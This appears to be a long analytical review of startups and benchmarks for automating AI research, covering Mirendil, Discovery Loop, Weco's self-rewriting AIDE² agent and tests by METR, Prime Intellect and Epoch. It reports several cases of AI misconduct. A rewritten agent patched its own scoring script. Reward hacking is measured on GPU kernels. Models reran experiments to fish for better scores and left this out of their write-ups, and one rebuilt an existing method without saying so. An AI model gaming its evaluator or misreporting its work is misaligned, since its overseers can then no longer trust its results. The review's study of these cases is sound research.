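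| Model | Bits per byte (lower is better) | A million bytes compressed to | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 0.193 | 24,100 bytes | Post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | 27,800 bytes | Base |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | 30,300 bytes | Post-trained |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | 30,400 bytes | Base |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | 30,900 bytes | Base |

A base model has only been through pretraining. Post-training usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting raw text, because it pulls the model towards giving useful answers. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has been post-trained, so it is probably further ahead than the table shows, as 凤凰网 points out. The same reasoning weakens Mirendil-Base's win over GLM-5.3, which has also been post-trained. The only like-for-like comparisons are with the DeepSeek and Nemotron base models. Mirendil-Base needs 9% fewer bits than the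 DeepSeek model and 10% fewer than the Nemotron model.

Mirendil's model also had an advantage over the other two because Mirendil built it for code, while they are general models trained partly on other data. A model specialized in code should predict code better than a general model trained with the same computing power. Mirendil's model may also have been trained on more recent code, which helps with newly published repositories that use the latest libraries.

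Magic, another small AI developer, tested the same DeepSeek base model on a collection of private code. Its September report, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), gives a score of 0.202 bits per byte, whereas Mirendil measured 0.243 on a small sample of seven repositories that it chose itself. The choice of repositories thus changed DeepSeek's score by 0.041, about twice Mirendil-Base's lead over DeepSeek.

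A lead of 0.021 could still be equivalent to a large increase in training compute. A tenfold increase lowered the loss of Magic's own model on the company's private code from 0.222 to 0.202, and the next tenfold increase lowered it only to 0.194. If Mirendil-Base keeps its lead on other code, it is a strong model for its price.

The low price is weaker evidence that agents help, though. Magic says that a model from a single training run costing about $4 million beat every publicly available open base model on its tests of this kind, and it attributes the result to a more efficient training recipe. Mirendil's figure covers a whole project, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that by the autumn of 2026 skilled small teams could train a competitive base model fairly cheaply.

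A bits-per-byte score also measures only how well a model predicts code, not whether it can find a bug or finish a piece of software, which is what Mirendil's customers would pay for.

To show that agents replaced a team, Mirendil would need a comparison group, because one researcher's success may reflect talent as well as the agents' contribution. A trial with small models would be affordable. Twenty researchers could each get the same computing budget and a month to train the best coding model they can, and a random half would work without agents. A second trial could compare single researchers using agents with teams of five working without them, which is closer to what the company claims. Mirendil could also publish a log of the researcher's interventions, including whether the researcher or an agent first proposed each change that helped. Another group could then try to repeat the result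 on a similar budget, and outsiders could score the model on repositories they choose.

The larger models will provide some evidence sooner. Mirendil-Base-Large, with between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, was about 80% through its training in October. Mirendil-Base-XL, with between 2 and 10 trillion, was 19% through and had almost caught up with the Large model's score at that point. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that both were improving as Mirendil expected for their size. Bigger runs fail in more ways and each failure costs more, so these runs will test whether agent-written software is reliable.

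### Fern, Lor and the customers

Within three weeks of the October report, Mirendil had introduced two products. One of them, Fern, is a version of Mirendil-Base that the company post-trained for coding and research. Its context, the text it can take into account at one time, holds up to 10 million tokens, or about 40 million characters. Mirendil (2026) says this is enough for days of an agent's work.

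A long context is useful in research because the cause of a failure may lie far from where it shows up. If a training run goes wrong on its fourth day, the cause could be a setting that an agent changed on the first. An agent with a smaller context has to work from summaries, which may omit that setting. But the 10 million figure is only the amount of text that Fern accepts. MoveTheNeedle.news rightly treats Fern's ability to find the relevant line in that text as a separate question. Outsiders could not easily test this ability in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported that access to Fern was still "coming soon".

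Lor is the platform the agents run on. It can coordinate hundreds of them for days at a time as they write code and run experiments in parallel. It works with other developers' models as well as Fern. A researcher can watch each agent, stop it, and review the results before choosing what to do next. Mirendil uses Lor every day for its own work. In November, Lor was free to outside users, by invitation only.

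Mirendil hopes to sell this to people who are not AI researchers. Neyshabur calls the idea "AI for AI for science". The company would help a biologist's laboratory train its own model rather than give the biologist a general chatbot. Dina gives the example of a university group that builds a model of drug targets without a machine-learning team. MoveTheNeedle.news describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants to know when a machine is drifting out of alignment. Its engineers would define what counts as an early warning and test the result on the machine, while Lor's agents would write the training code and run the experiments on the company's data.

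The October result doesn't fully support this plan, because the agents on Mirendil-Base were directed by an expert who knew what to try and which results to believe. A biology group with no machine-learning staff lacks that knowledge. Its members might not notice that a model looks accurate only because some test examples were also in the training data, and the agents, which have a goal to meet, might not tell them. The biologists do know their own field and can check a prediction about a protein in the laboratory, but for many customers that check would be slow and somewhat expensive.

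Cost is another obstacle. A university group could not spend $10 million on a model, though most specialised models would be much smaller than Mirendil-Base. Many customers, particularly those with little data, would do better to adapt an existing model than to pretrain one. Lor could help with that too, but then it would compete with the ordinary coding agents that many scientists already have. Mirendil has not shown that Lor lets an outside team build a model it could not have built otherwise. One such example, with the costs included, would support the business plan better than another model from Mirendil's own staff.

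### Discovery Loop

Four of Google's best-known engineers and researchers left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, its chief executive, and Sanjay Ghemawat designed much of the software that lets Google store data and run calculations across thousands of machines. Quoc Le worked on neural architecture search, an earlier attempt to have programs design neural networks. Oriol Vinyals was one of Gemini's leaders. In Jacobs and Dean's *Radical Reads Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*, Dean says the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years.

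Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion seed round on December 2. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led it, and the other investors included Alphabet, Google's parent company, and more than 200 individuals, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose its valuation, and that Business Insider had described talks in August at around $10 billion. Discovery Loop has 43 staff, so it has raised about $28 million per person, most of which it can spend on chips.

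Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its aim, according to Dean (2026) in *Our Seed Round*, is to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster. This purpose gives the directors a lot of freedom and no particular reason to slow down.

The company's stated plan goes beyond helping its staff. Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop*, an investor's summary, describes AI systems that will propose experiments, run thousands of them in parallel, learn from the results and repeat. The systems will start with machine learning, which makes Discovery Loop its own first customer, and later move on to the physical sciences. If the plan works, the company will look more like Recursive. For now, Dean describes an unusually productive small team and says only that "we're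 starting to close the loop".

### Infrastructure for agents

Dean says that within days of the launch the company had organised its work around software of its own. It built four systems:

- a version control system, which records every change to the code and lets many contributors work on it at once
- a distributed file system, which spreads data over many machines
- a cluster scheduler, which decides which job runs on which chips and when
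- a coding harness designed for collaboration.

Good versions of most of these already exist, and most startups would use them, but there are sensible reasons to build new ones for agents. The usual tools suit people, who make a few changes a day and talk to each other when two changes clash. A thousand agents could make changes every minute. If the company's own software records which version of the code produced each result and controls the queue for the chips, an agent can start an experiment, trace a gain to the change that caused it and pass the change on without waiting for anybody. Dean says this control lets the company improve its systems automatically from what it observes.

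The speed of this work may be the most interesting claim in the announcement. Systems of this kind have taken large companies years to develop. But Dean and Ghemawat had designed some of the best-known examples, so they knew which designs worked. A first version that serves 43 colleagues also needs far less than one that serves a company of Google's size. Agents surely helped, but it would be hard even for people inside the company to estimate how much.

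### What 5,000 loops amount to

Discovery Loop says it has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure or solve smaller problems that matter for its future plans. Over about three months, that is about 56 loops a day, or 1.3 per person with a staff of 43. The actual rate per person was higher, because the company started with four people and hired the rest along the way, but it was probably still only a few a day.

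Whether 5,000 loops is a lot depends on what a loop is, which Dean does not define. If a loop is a single cycle of idea, experiment and check, a hobby project could match the total, since one GPU could complete 5,000 in two and a half weeks at autoresearch's pace. If each loop is a whole campaign like Karpathy's run of about 700 changes, the company has carried out about 3.5 million experiments, which would make this one of the largest research programmes in the field.

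Discovery Loop plans to run thousands of experiments at once. The average number of loops in progress equals the number started each day multiplied by how many days each one lasts. At 56 loops a day, the company would have 1,000 running at once only if each lasted about 18 days. Either the loops are long, or each contains many experiments, or the company has not yet reached the scale it is aiming for.

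The number of attempts also doesn't measure how many succeeded. In Karpathy's run, about 3% of the changes helped, and at that rate 5,000 attempts would yield roughly 140 improvements. Some would be tiny, and some would overlap, so adopting one would remove the benefit of another. The value of the rest would depend on what they improved. A 1% faster file system and a 1% better training method each count as one success, but only the training method makes the models better.

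### "At least 10x"

Dean also writes that, "based on various metrics", the company is at least ten times as productive per person as what its members have seen elsewhere. That would mean its 43 people do the work of at least 430. Dean does not name the metrics or the organisations being compared.

The choice of metric could account for most of the figure. Agents can easily multiply the lines of code or number of changes per person by ten without a similar rise in useful results. Experiments per person depend heavily on chips per person, so a company that gives each researcher ten times as much computing power can expect several times as many experiments, with or without agents. Dean says that Discovery Loop already runs experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations, which suggests that it has a lot of computing power per person.

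The company also differs from a large lab in ways that have little to do with AI. It has no old code to maintain and no users to support. It received thousands of applications in its first 24 hours and held more than 400 interviews before it had an office. Three of its staff hold the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for computer scientists. Such a team would probably get more done per person than a typical department at Google even without agents. Any team also tends to make the easiest progress in the first months of a project.

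A tenfold gain is plausible on some well-chosen tasks, but it is a much stronger claim when it covers all of a researcher's work, including deciding what to do and understanding why something failed.

Discovery Loop could test its claim quite cheaply by randomly assigning several hundred similar tasks to be done with or without agents, then comparing the time and computing power each group needed to reach the same result. This would hold talent and infrastructure constant. To support the comparison with other organisations, it would have to name its baseline and measure finished results, such as the cost of training a model to a fixed quality. For the loops, it could publish the share of changes that still helped when staff retested them on a larger model.

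The first outside evidence may come from Discovery Loop's partners. Dean says the company has begun to share early results with a small group of other companies. If one of them applied Discovery Loop's methods to its own training runs and reported lower costs than its own engineers had achieved, the claim would rest on measurements made outside Discovery Loop.

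## Weco AI: an agent that rewrites a research agent

Weco AI has raised $8 million, less than 1% of what Mirendil or Discovery Loop has raised. Even so, it has made the most direct attempt of any of these companies to demonstrate recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 it announced AIDE², a system that spent eight days rewriting a research agent's code without human help. The final agent matched or beat one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Weco also tested whether a rewritten agent was better at rewriting agents, but the result was inconclusive.

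### AIDE, a search through programs

Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu co-founded Weco in 2023 and still lead it. Golden Ventures led its seed round in 2025, according to *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026), the page for a conference talk. Weco sells what its *Overview* calls an autoresearch engine. A customer supplies code and a script that prints a score, and the engine rewrites the code to improve the score. One customer, Vardera, uses it to detect fraud. Weco reports that Vardera's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose by 17.7%.

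The engine runs on an agent called AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats machine-learning engineering as a search through a tree of programs. The agent can draft a new program, debug a broken one or improve a working one. It makes only one change per improvement so that it can measure the effect. Unlike autoresearch, AIDE keeps every attempt and uses a fixed rule to pick which one to work on next.

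In early results, a better harness helped about as much as a better model. On MLE-Bench, OpenAI's collection of data-science competitions, AIDE with the model GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions, about twice the 4.4% that another agent, OpenHands, achieved with the same model. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger o1-preview roughly doubled AIDE's rate, to 16.9%.

### One cycle of AIDE²

AIDE² applies the same search to AIDE itself. Weco's full account of the system, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI research tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code.

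In each cycle, the outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The outer agent may change how the research agent chooses which program to work on, what it remembers, how it words its prompts and which solution it finally submits. The outer agent may not change the language models, the budgets or the rule for accepting a rewrite.

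The system then tests the rewritten agent on three kinds of task: training a model to score well on a given measure, finding good algorithms for contest puzzles, and improving another agent's harness, which is close to the outer agent's own job. Every agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, covering both the language model and the cost of running the programs, so an agent can't get a better grade by spending more.

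While it works, the research agent sees only a public score. When the money runs out it submits one solution, and the system scores that solution on private data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here r₁ is the private score of agent a's solution to the first task, and T is the number of tasks. In practice the system runs each task several times and averages the results. If the grade beats the previous best, the rewritten agent becomes the starting point for the next cycle. Otherwise the system keeps the old one.

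Without the private scores, the loop would have accepted about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade, because they had beaten the previous best on the public scores. But the outer agent sees the private grades, and a search that makes 99 attempts against the same grade will partly overfit to the graded tasks. The evidence from outside benchmarks therefore matters more than the grade.

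### Eight days and seven accepted rewrites

The main run produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the agent that Weco's engineers had built. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The seven rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so some of the seven gains may be due to chance.

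Weco then tested the agents on four benchmarks it had not used in the selection. Its July announcement covered three of them, and the September paper added FML-Bench, a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks. ALE-Bench consists of difficult puzzles from programming contests. In WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used in the selection. Higher scores are better throughout, and the ± figures are one standard error.

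| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, as a fraction) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (% improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

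The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent, and the gains carried over to new tasks. Its advantage over the human-built agent was less consistent. It won easily on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was no better than the starting agent there. The two tied on FML-Bench, and the final agent's lead on MLE-Bench was about the size of the statistical error. On the weather task, both rewritten agents found essentially the same solution on all three attempts, while the human-built agent came close to it at most once. That looks like a real gain in reliability, though the evidence comes from a single task.

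The successful rewrites mostly changed how the agent allocates its attempts. The starting agent nearly always worked on its highest-scoring program, which can trap it in one approach. The final agent divides its attempts among five styles, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and gives more attempts to those that do well. Every five steps, it also continues its best program in a different style.

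The starting agent put its whole history into each prompt, while the final one uses a short summary. On two of the benchmarks, this makes its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which leaves money for more experiments. The rule for choosing between styles is a standard method from 2002. As in Recursive's June runs, the system did well by combining known techniques.

The final agent's code also included a patch to one task's private scoring script, which had failed every test case if a single one failed. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a review of the field, states that self-improving systems cannot change their own evaluator, but this agent could in at least this case. The repair was legitimate and useful, but it probably also raised the agent's score without making it a better researcher. An agent that can repair its scoring script might also be able to corrupt it.

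### Eight days against two years

The eight-day run depended on the two years of human engineering before it, because the outer agent was the human-built agent itself, running on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the one inside the research agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's account of the July announcement, concludes that a machine can now improve a harness roughly 100 times as fast as people can. Two years is about 91 times as long as eight days, but this comparison leaves out the run's dependence on the earlier work.

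Weco's engineers also worked with weaker models for most of that time, and they were building a product. Their agent has to fit customers' systems and existing features, which none of these benchmarks measures. Srikanth and colleagues admit that the rewritten agents are complex, hard to interpret and awkward to deploy. They cannot say which parts produce the gains. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a lucky result, but it changed none of the choices when they replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

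A fair comparison would give a few good engineers the starting agent, the same models and the same testing budget for eight days. The engineers might well lose, since the system graded roughly a dozen rewrites a day and could run around the clock. But their loss would show only that the system can beat eight days of human work, not two years of it.

### The fall in reward hacking

Weco used GPU kernels, a kind of task missing from the selection set, to test whether the loop had produced agents that were better at gaming scores. Each agent tried to speed up a kernel and saw only the kernel's speed in isolation. Researchers then used the kernel to train a small model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had looked more than 2% faster but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

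By this measure, the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at the end. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. Weco's July announcement reported a fall from 63% to 34%, with 42% for the human-built agent, according to Noqta. Both report a fall, but the September paper gives a fuller account.

With only 38 cases, the September percentages correspond to 21 hacks for the starting agent, 12 for the final agent and 15 for the human-built one. The drop from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the final agent's lead of three over the human-built agent could easily be chance. The measure also counts failures that involve no cheating, such as a kernel that the agent tuned too closely to the test input. An agent that rarely speeds up a kernel also has fewer chances to be counted as hacking, so the result would be more convincing alongside the speedups that survived in training.

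The private grades probably helped, because they gave no credit for solutions that worked only on the public score. The final agent's prompts also include a fixed reminder that private data will decide the result. Srikanth and colleagues do not claim to know which rewrite caused the fall.

### Did the improved agent become a better improver?

Weco calls its loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next cycle edits. Autoresearch would nearly qualify by that standard, since each accepted training file becomes the next one to edit. The definition given earlier also requires that the improvements make the system better at producing further improvements. The eight-day run could not show this, because the same human-built agent made every change to the agent being improved.

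One could test this by having the original agent and the improved agent each work on a fresh system, with the same models, budget and number of attempts. If the improved agent's system gains more, improving the agent has made it better at making improvements. If the gains are equal, the loop has produced a better research agent but has not become faster.

Weco ran a version of this experiment, which it calls the ignition test. It had two outer agents try to further improve the research agent from step 47. One was the step-47 agent itself, and the other was the human-built agent that had discovered it. Each made three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

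The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other agent. If the difference is real, the loop would cost about half as much to run, because it would need half as many attempts. But three runs of each agent are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. They can say only that the step-47 agent was not obviously worse.

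The test may also have left too little room for a difference to appear. Both sides began with an agent that five rewrites had already improved, and both finished close to the 0.778 that the main run had reached. The tasks may not allow a much higher score. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a common problem, in which an agent stops improving once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. Starting from a weaker agent and comparing the results on outside benchmarks would give a clearer answer. Weco could also put the original starting agent in the outer loop, to see whether the rewrites had made the agent any better at improving agents.

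Weco says more runs would be too expensive. Its six runs required grading about 300 rewrites, three times as many as the main run. Recursive has raised about 80 times as much money as Weco and could afford a much larger test.

Weco claims less than the word "recursive" suggests. On its own scale, Level 1 means a sustained net improvement and Level 2 means ignition. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) notes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that Weco claims only Level 1 and that people still set the goals, tests and budget. Noqta reports that Weco wrote in July, "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

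### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system released in 2025 by Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory, came closer to recursion in one respect. Coding agents from its archive modify their own code, and the system then tests the offspring on programming tasks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains that an improved agent writes the next version, although the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. The system's weakness is that it selects agents for their programming skill and assumes that good programmers are also good at improving themselves. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, which is closer to what the ignition test tries to measure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places this approach in the same line of research.

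### A harness around a fixed model

AIDE² never changed the parameters of any language model. The research agent used Gemini 3 Flash throughout the run, and all its gains came from using that model better. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that researchers now often use "recursive self-improvement" to describe loops like this, in which the model stays frozen.

A better harness can still make up for a weaker model. In a separate test on ALE-Bench with $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 with the original one. Part of the overall gain came from preventing runs from stopping early, as 48 of the original agent's runs in this test did when their prompts grew too long.

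On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results. A strong model may already do some of what the harness was designed to do. No search procedure can make a model propose an idea it is unable to produce, and the harness helps less as results approach the best the model can achieve.

Other researchers have started to work on the parameters directly. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes Self-Rewriting, an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters. The model improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. AIDE² would need a better model to keep improving beyond the limits of its harness, and training one takes far more computing power than a company with $8 million can buy.

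## Tests of how far agents get on their own

Every company described so far is betting that agents can do research, not just the engineering around it. The companies' own results can't settle whether agents can, because each company picked its own tasks and published what worked. In 2026, several groups tested agents by giving them a research task, a budget and a human result to match. The agents failed outright in some of these tests, and in one the best model beat the experts.

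### Catching up with the speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce each record in the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from the previous one. The agents ran on R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models from early 2025. They fell short of the human speedups even with a detailed explanation of the code changes, so engineering was still an obstacle at that point.

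*NanoGPT-Bench*, which the startup Intology published in May 2026, required agents to find the improvements themselves. Each had about 2.7 days to try to match five months of human progress, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs and no internet access. Intology found that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3% of that progress. The agents spent most of their computing power on tuning settings such as the learning rate. Claude Code and autoresearch discussed changes to the algorithm more often, but tended to avoid implementing them.

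Intology has an interest in this result because it builds its own research agent, Locus, which shares credit for one speedrun record. The comparison is also harsh on the agents, because 2.7 days is less than 2% of five months. If the agents had kept up that pace, they would have overtaken the human contestants within about a month.

METR's experiment of July 2026 suggests that agents would not have sustained their earlier progress. METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, with 32 H100s, to improve on the speedrun record from March. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that retesting confirmed. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

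METR estimates that each 1% gain costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, so $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%. It summarises each model's performance as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but these figures depend heavily on the cost of labour. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% gain cost $1,000 in labour, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more economical harness would save money but probably would not raise the final speedup.

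METR also had the speedrun's maintainer review the changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 50–60% of the measured speedup. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the software that feeds data to the chips, which the model found by timing each step of its own runs. The maintainer rejected others as brittle, including a rule from Opus 4.8 that kept training until the loss first reached the target. Most of the remaining changes just adjusted settings.

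The public history of the speedrun suggests something similar, though the evidence is weaker. In April METR sorted the 77 records by where the main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the total speedup, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. None of the four records that credit an agent used an invented idea. But only a third of the records since January 2025 did, so four records picked at random would include no invented ideas about one time in five. The four also came from specialised research systems, not from general coding agents like Claude Code.

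### With and without human records

Prime Intellect, a startup that trains models and builds tools for automated research, has run two much larger tests on a version of the speedrun called the optimizer track. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. They compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes a test in which Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on idle chips. They completed about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, both fewer than the human record of 2,990.

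It is open to dispute how much of this the agents achieved by themselves. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Prime Intellect engineer Bakouch (2026) explains that human contestants had overtaken the agents a day or two before publication. The team then restarted the agents and had them build on the latest human records. Claude improved on its previous best of 3,040 steps by 110 steps, but the human record accounts for 50 of those. Claude's final recipe also relied on optimizer ideas that other contestants had made public.

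Human contestants also build on each other's records, so the agents did nothing improper. But a company that hopes to replace researchers needs to know whether agents can make progress without people's ideas. Prime Intellect tested this in a separate run that required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also needed some supervision. Staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to enforce the rules or to restart Claude, which kept reporting that there was nothing left to try.

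For its August test, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and ran 18 models in 153 runs, each with eight H200s. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The latest human entry had a claimed count of 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds and reach an average loss slightly below the usual target, so passing by luck was very unlikely. The table shows the best runs of six models.

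| Model | Steps after one day | Fewest steps | Share of the human gain | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

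Fable 5's result is the best evidence from any speedrun that an agent can make sustained progress without looking at other people's work. Fable 5 made about half of its gain after the first day, whereas the agents in METR's runs made little further progress as they spent more. Small differences in the table are less meaningful, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day, about 8% of the human gain, and the team usually started three runs and continued only the best.

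Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they were more careful with evidence. They repeated borderline experiments before rejecting an idea, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried combining changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together, which a simple loop like autoresearch would miss. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

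GPT-5.5's results suggest how much the human records had helped it in the spring. In August, without those records, it needed 3,234 steps. In the spring it had reached 3,296 steps before it received any of Claude's notes, and it reached 2,950 only after the final restart. It also had far more time and computing power in the spring, so the records can't be the only reason its final result was better then. Even without the internet, a model can draw on papers it was trained on, which gives newer models an advantage.

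### A method the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI designed its InnovationEval to rule out this kind of help. It chose a human-written paper too recent for the models to have seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were each asked to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Their technique could differ from SDPO but had to be about as good.

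Neither came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, achieving 2% of SDPO's gain according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

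The models' write-ups gave a different impression. When the models got stuck, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. Both reports also described at length new mechanisms that had little effect, and hardly acknowledged the existing work behind them.

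Newer models did better, probably because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had seen the SDPO paper in training, so their scores can't be compared fairly with those of older models. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention this, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too fell short of the original result. So making the idea work was difficult, as well as coming up with it. A promising method can fail at first because of a wrong setting or a small bug, and an agent has to know when to persist.

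InnovationEval has covered only one method so far, SDPO, which is hard to match. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, while many other projects of that size produced nothing worth publishing. Epoch did not measure how often a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same starting code would find something as good. The agents did not match a successful paper, which is a higher standard than matching a typical researcher.

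### Two questions without a score

In both the speedruns and InnovationEval, people had already decided what counted as progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without that help. It took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU credits to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

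They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, however. The agents read the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both runs ended with more than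 half of the model budget unspent.

The agents could also consult AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. Many of its objections matched those of the human experts. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research design. Developers could perhaps train agents against such a reviewer, though Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognises bad papers or rejects everything.

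Unlike the models in InnovationEval, the agents did not fish for better results. They dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments failed, and provided code to reproduce their numbers. This may be because they had no score to inflate.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which could prejudice them against a different approach. But the faults they found were basic, and they credited the agents with a few minor findings of interest. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

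### A test that the best model won

The most favourable evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which aims to measure the part of research taste that consists of designing experiments and interpreting the results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent running on Opus 4.8 writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret, cover work such as selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts.

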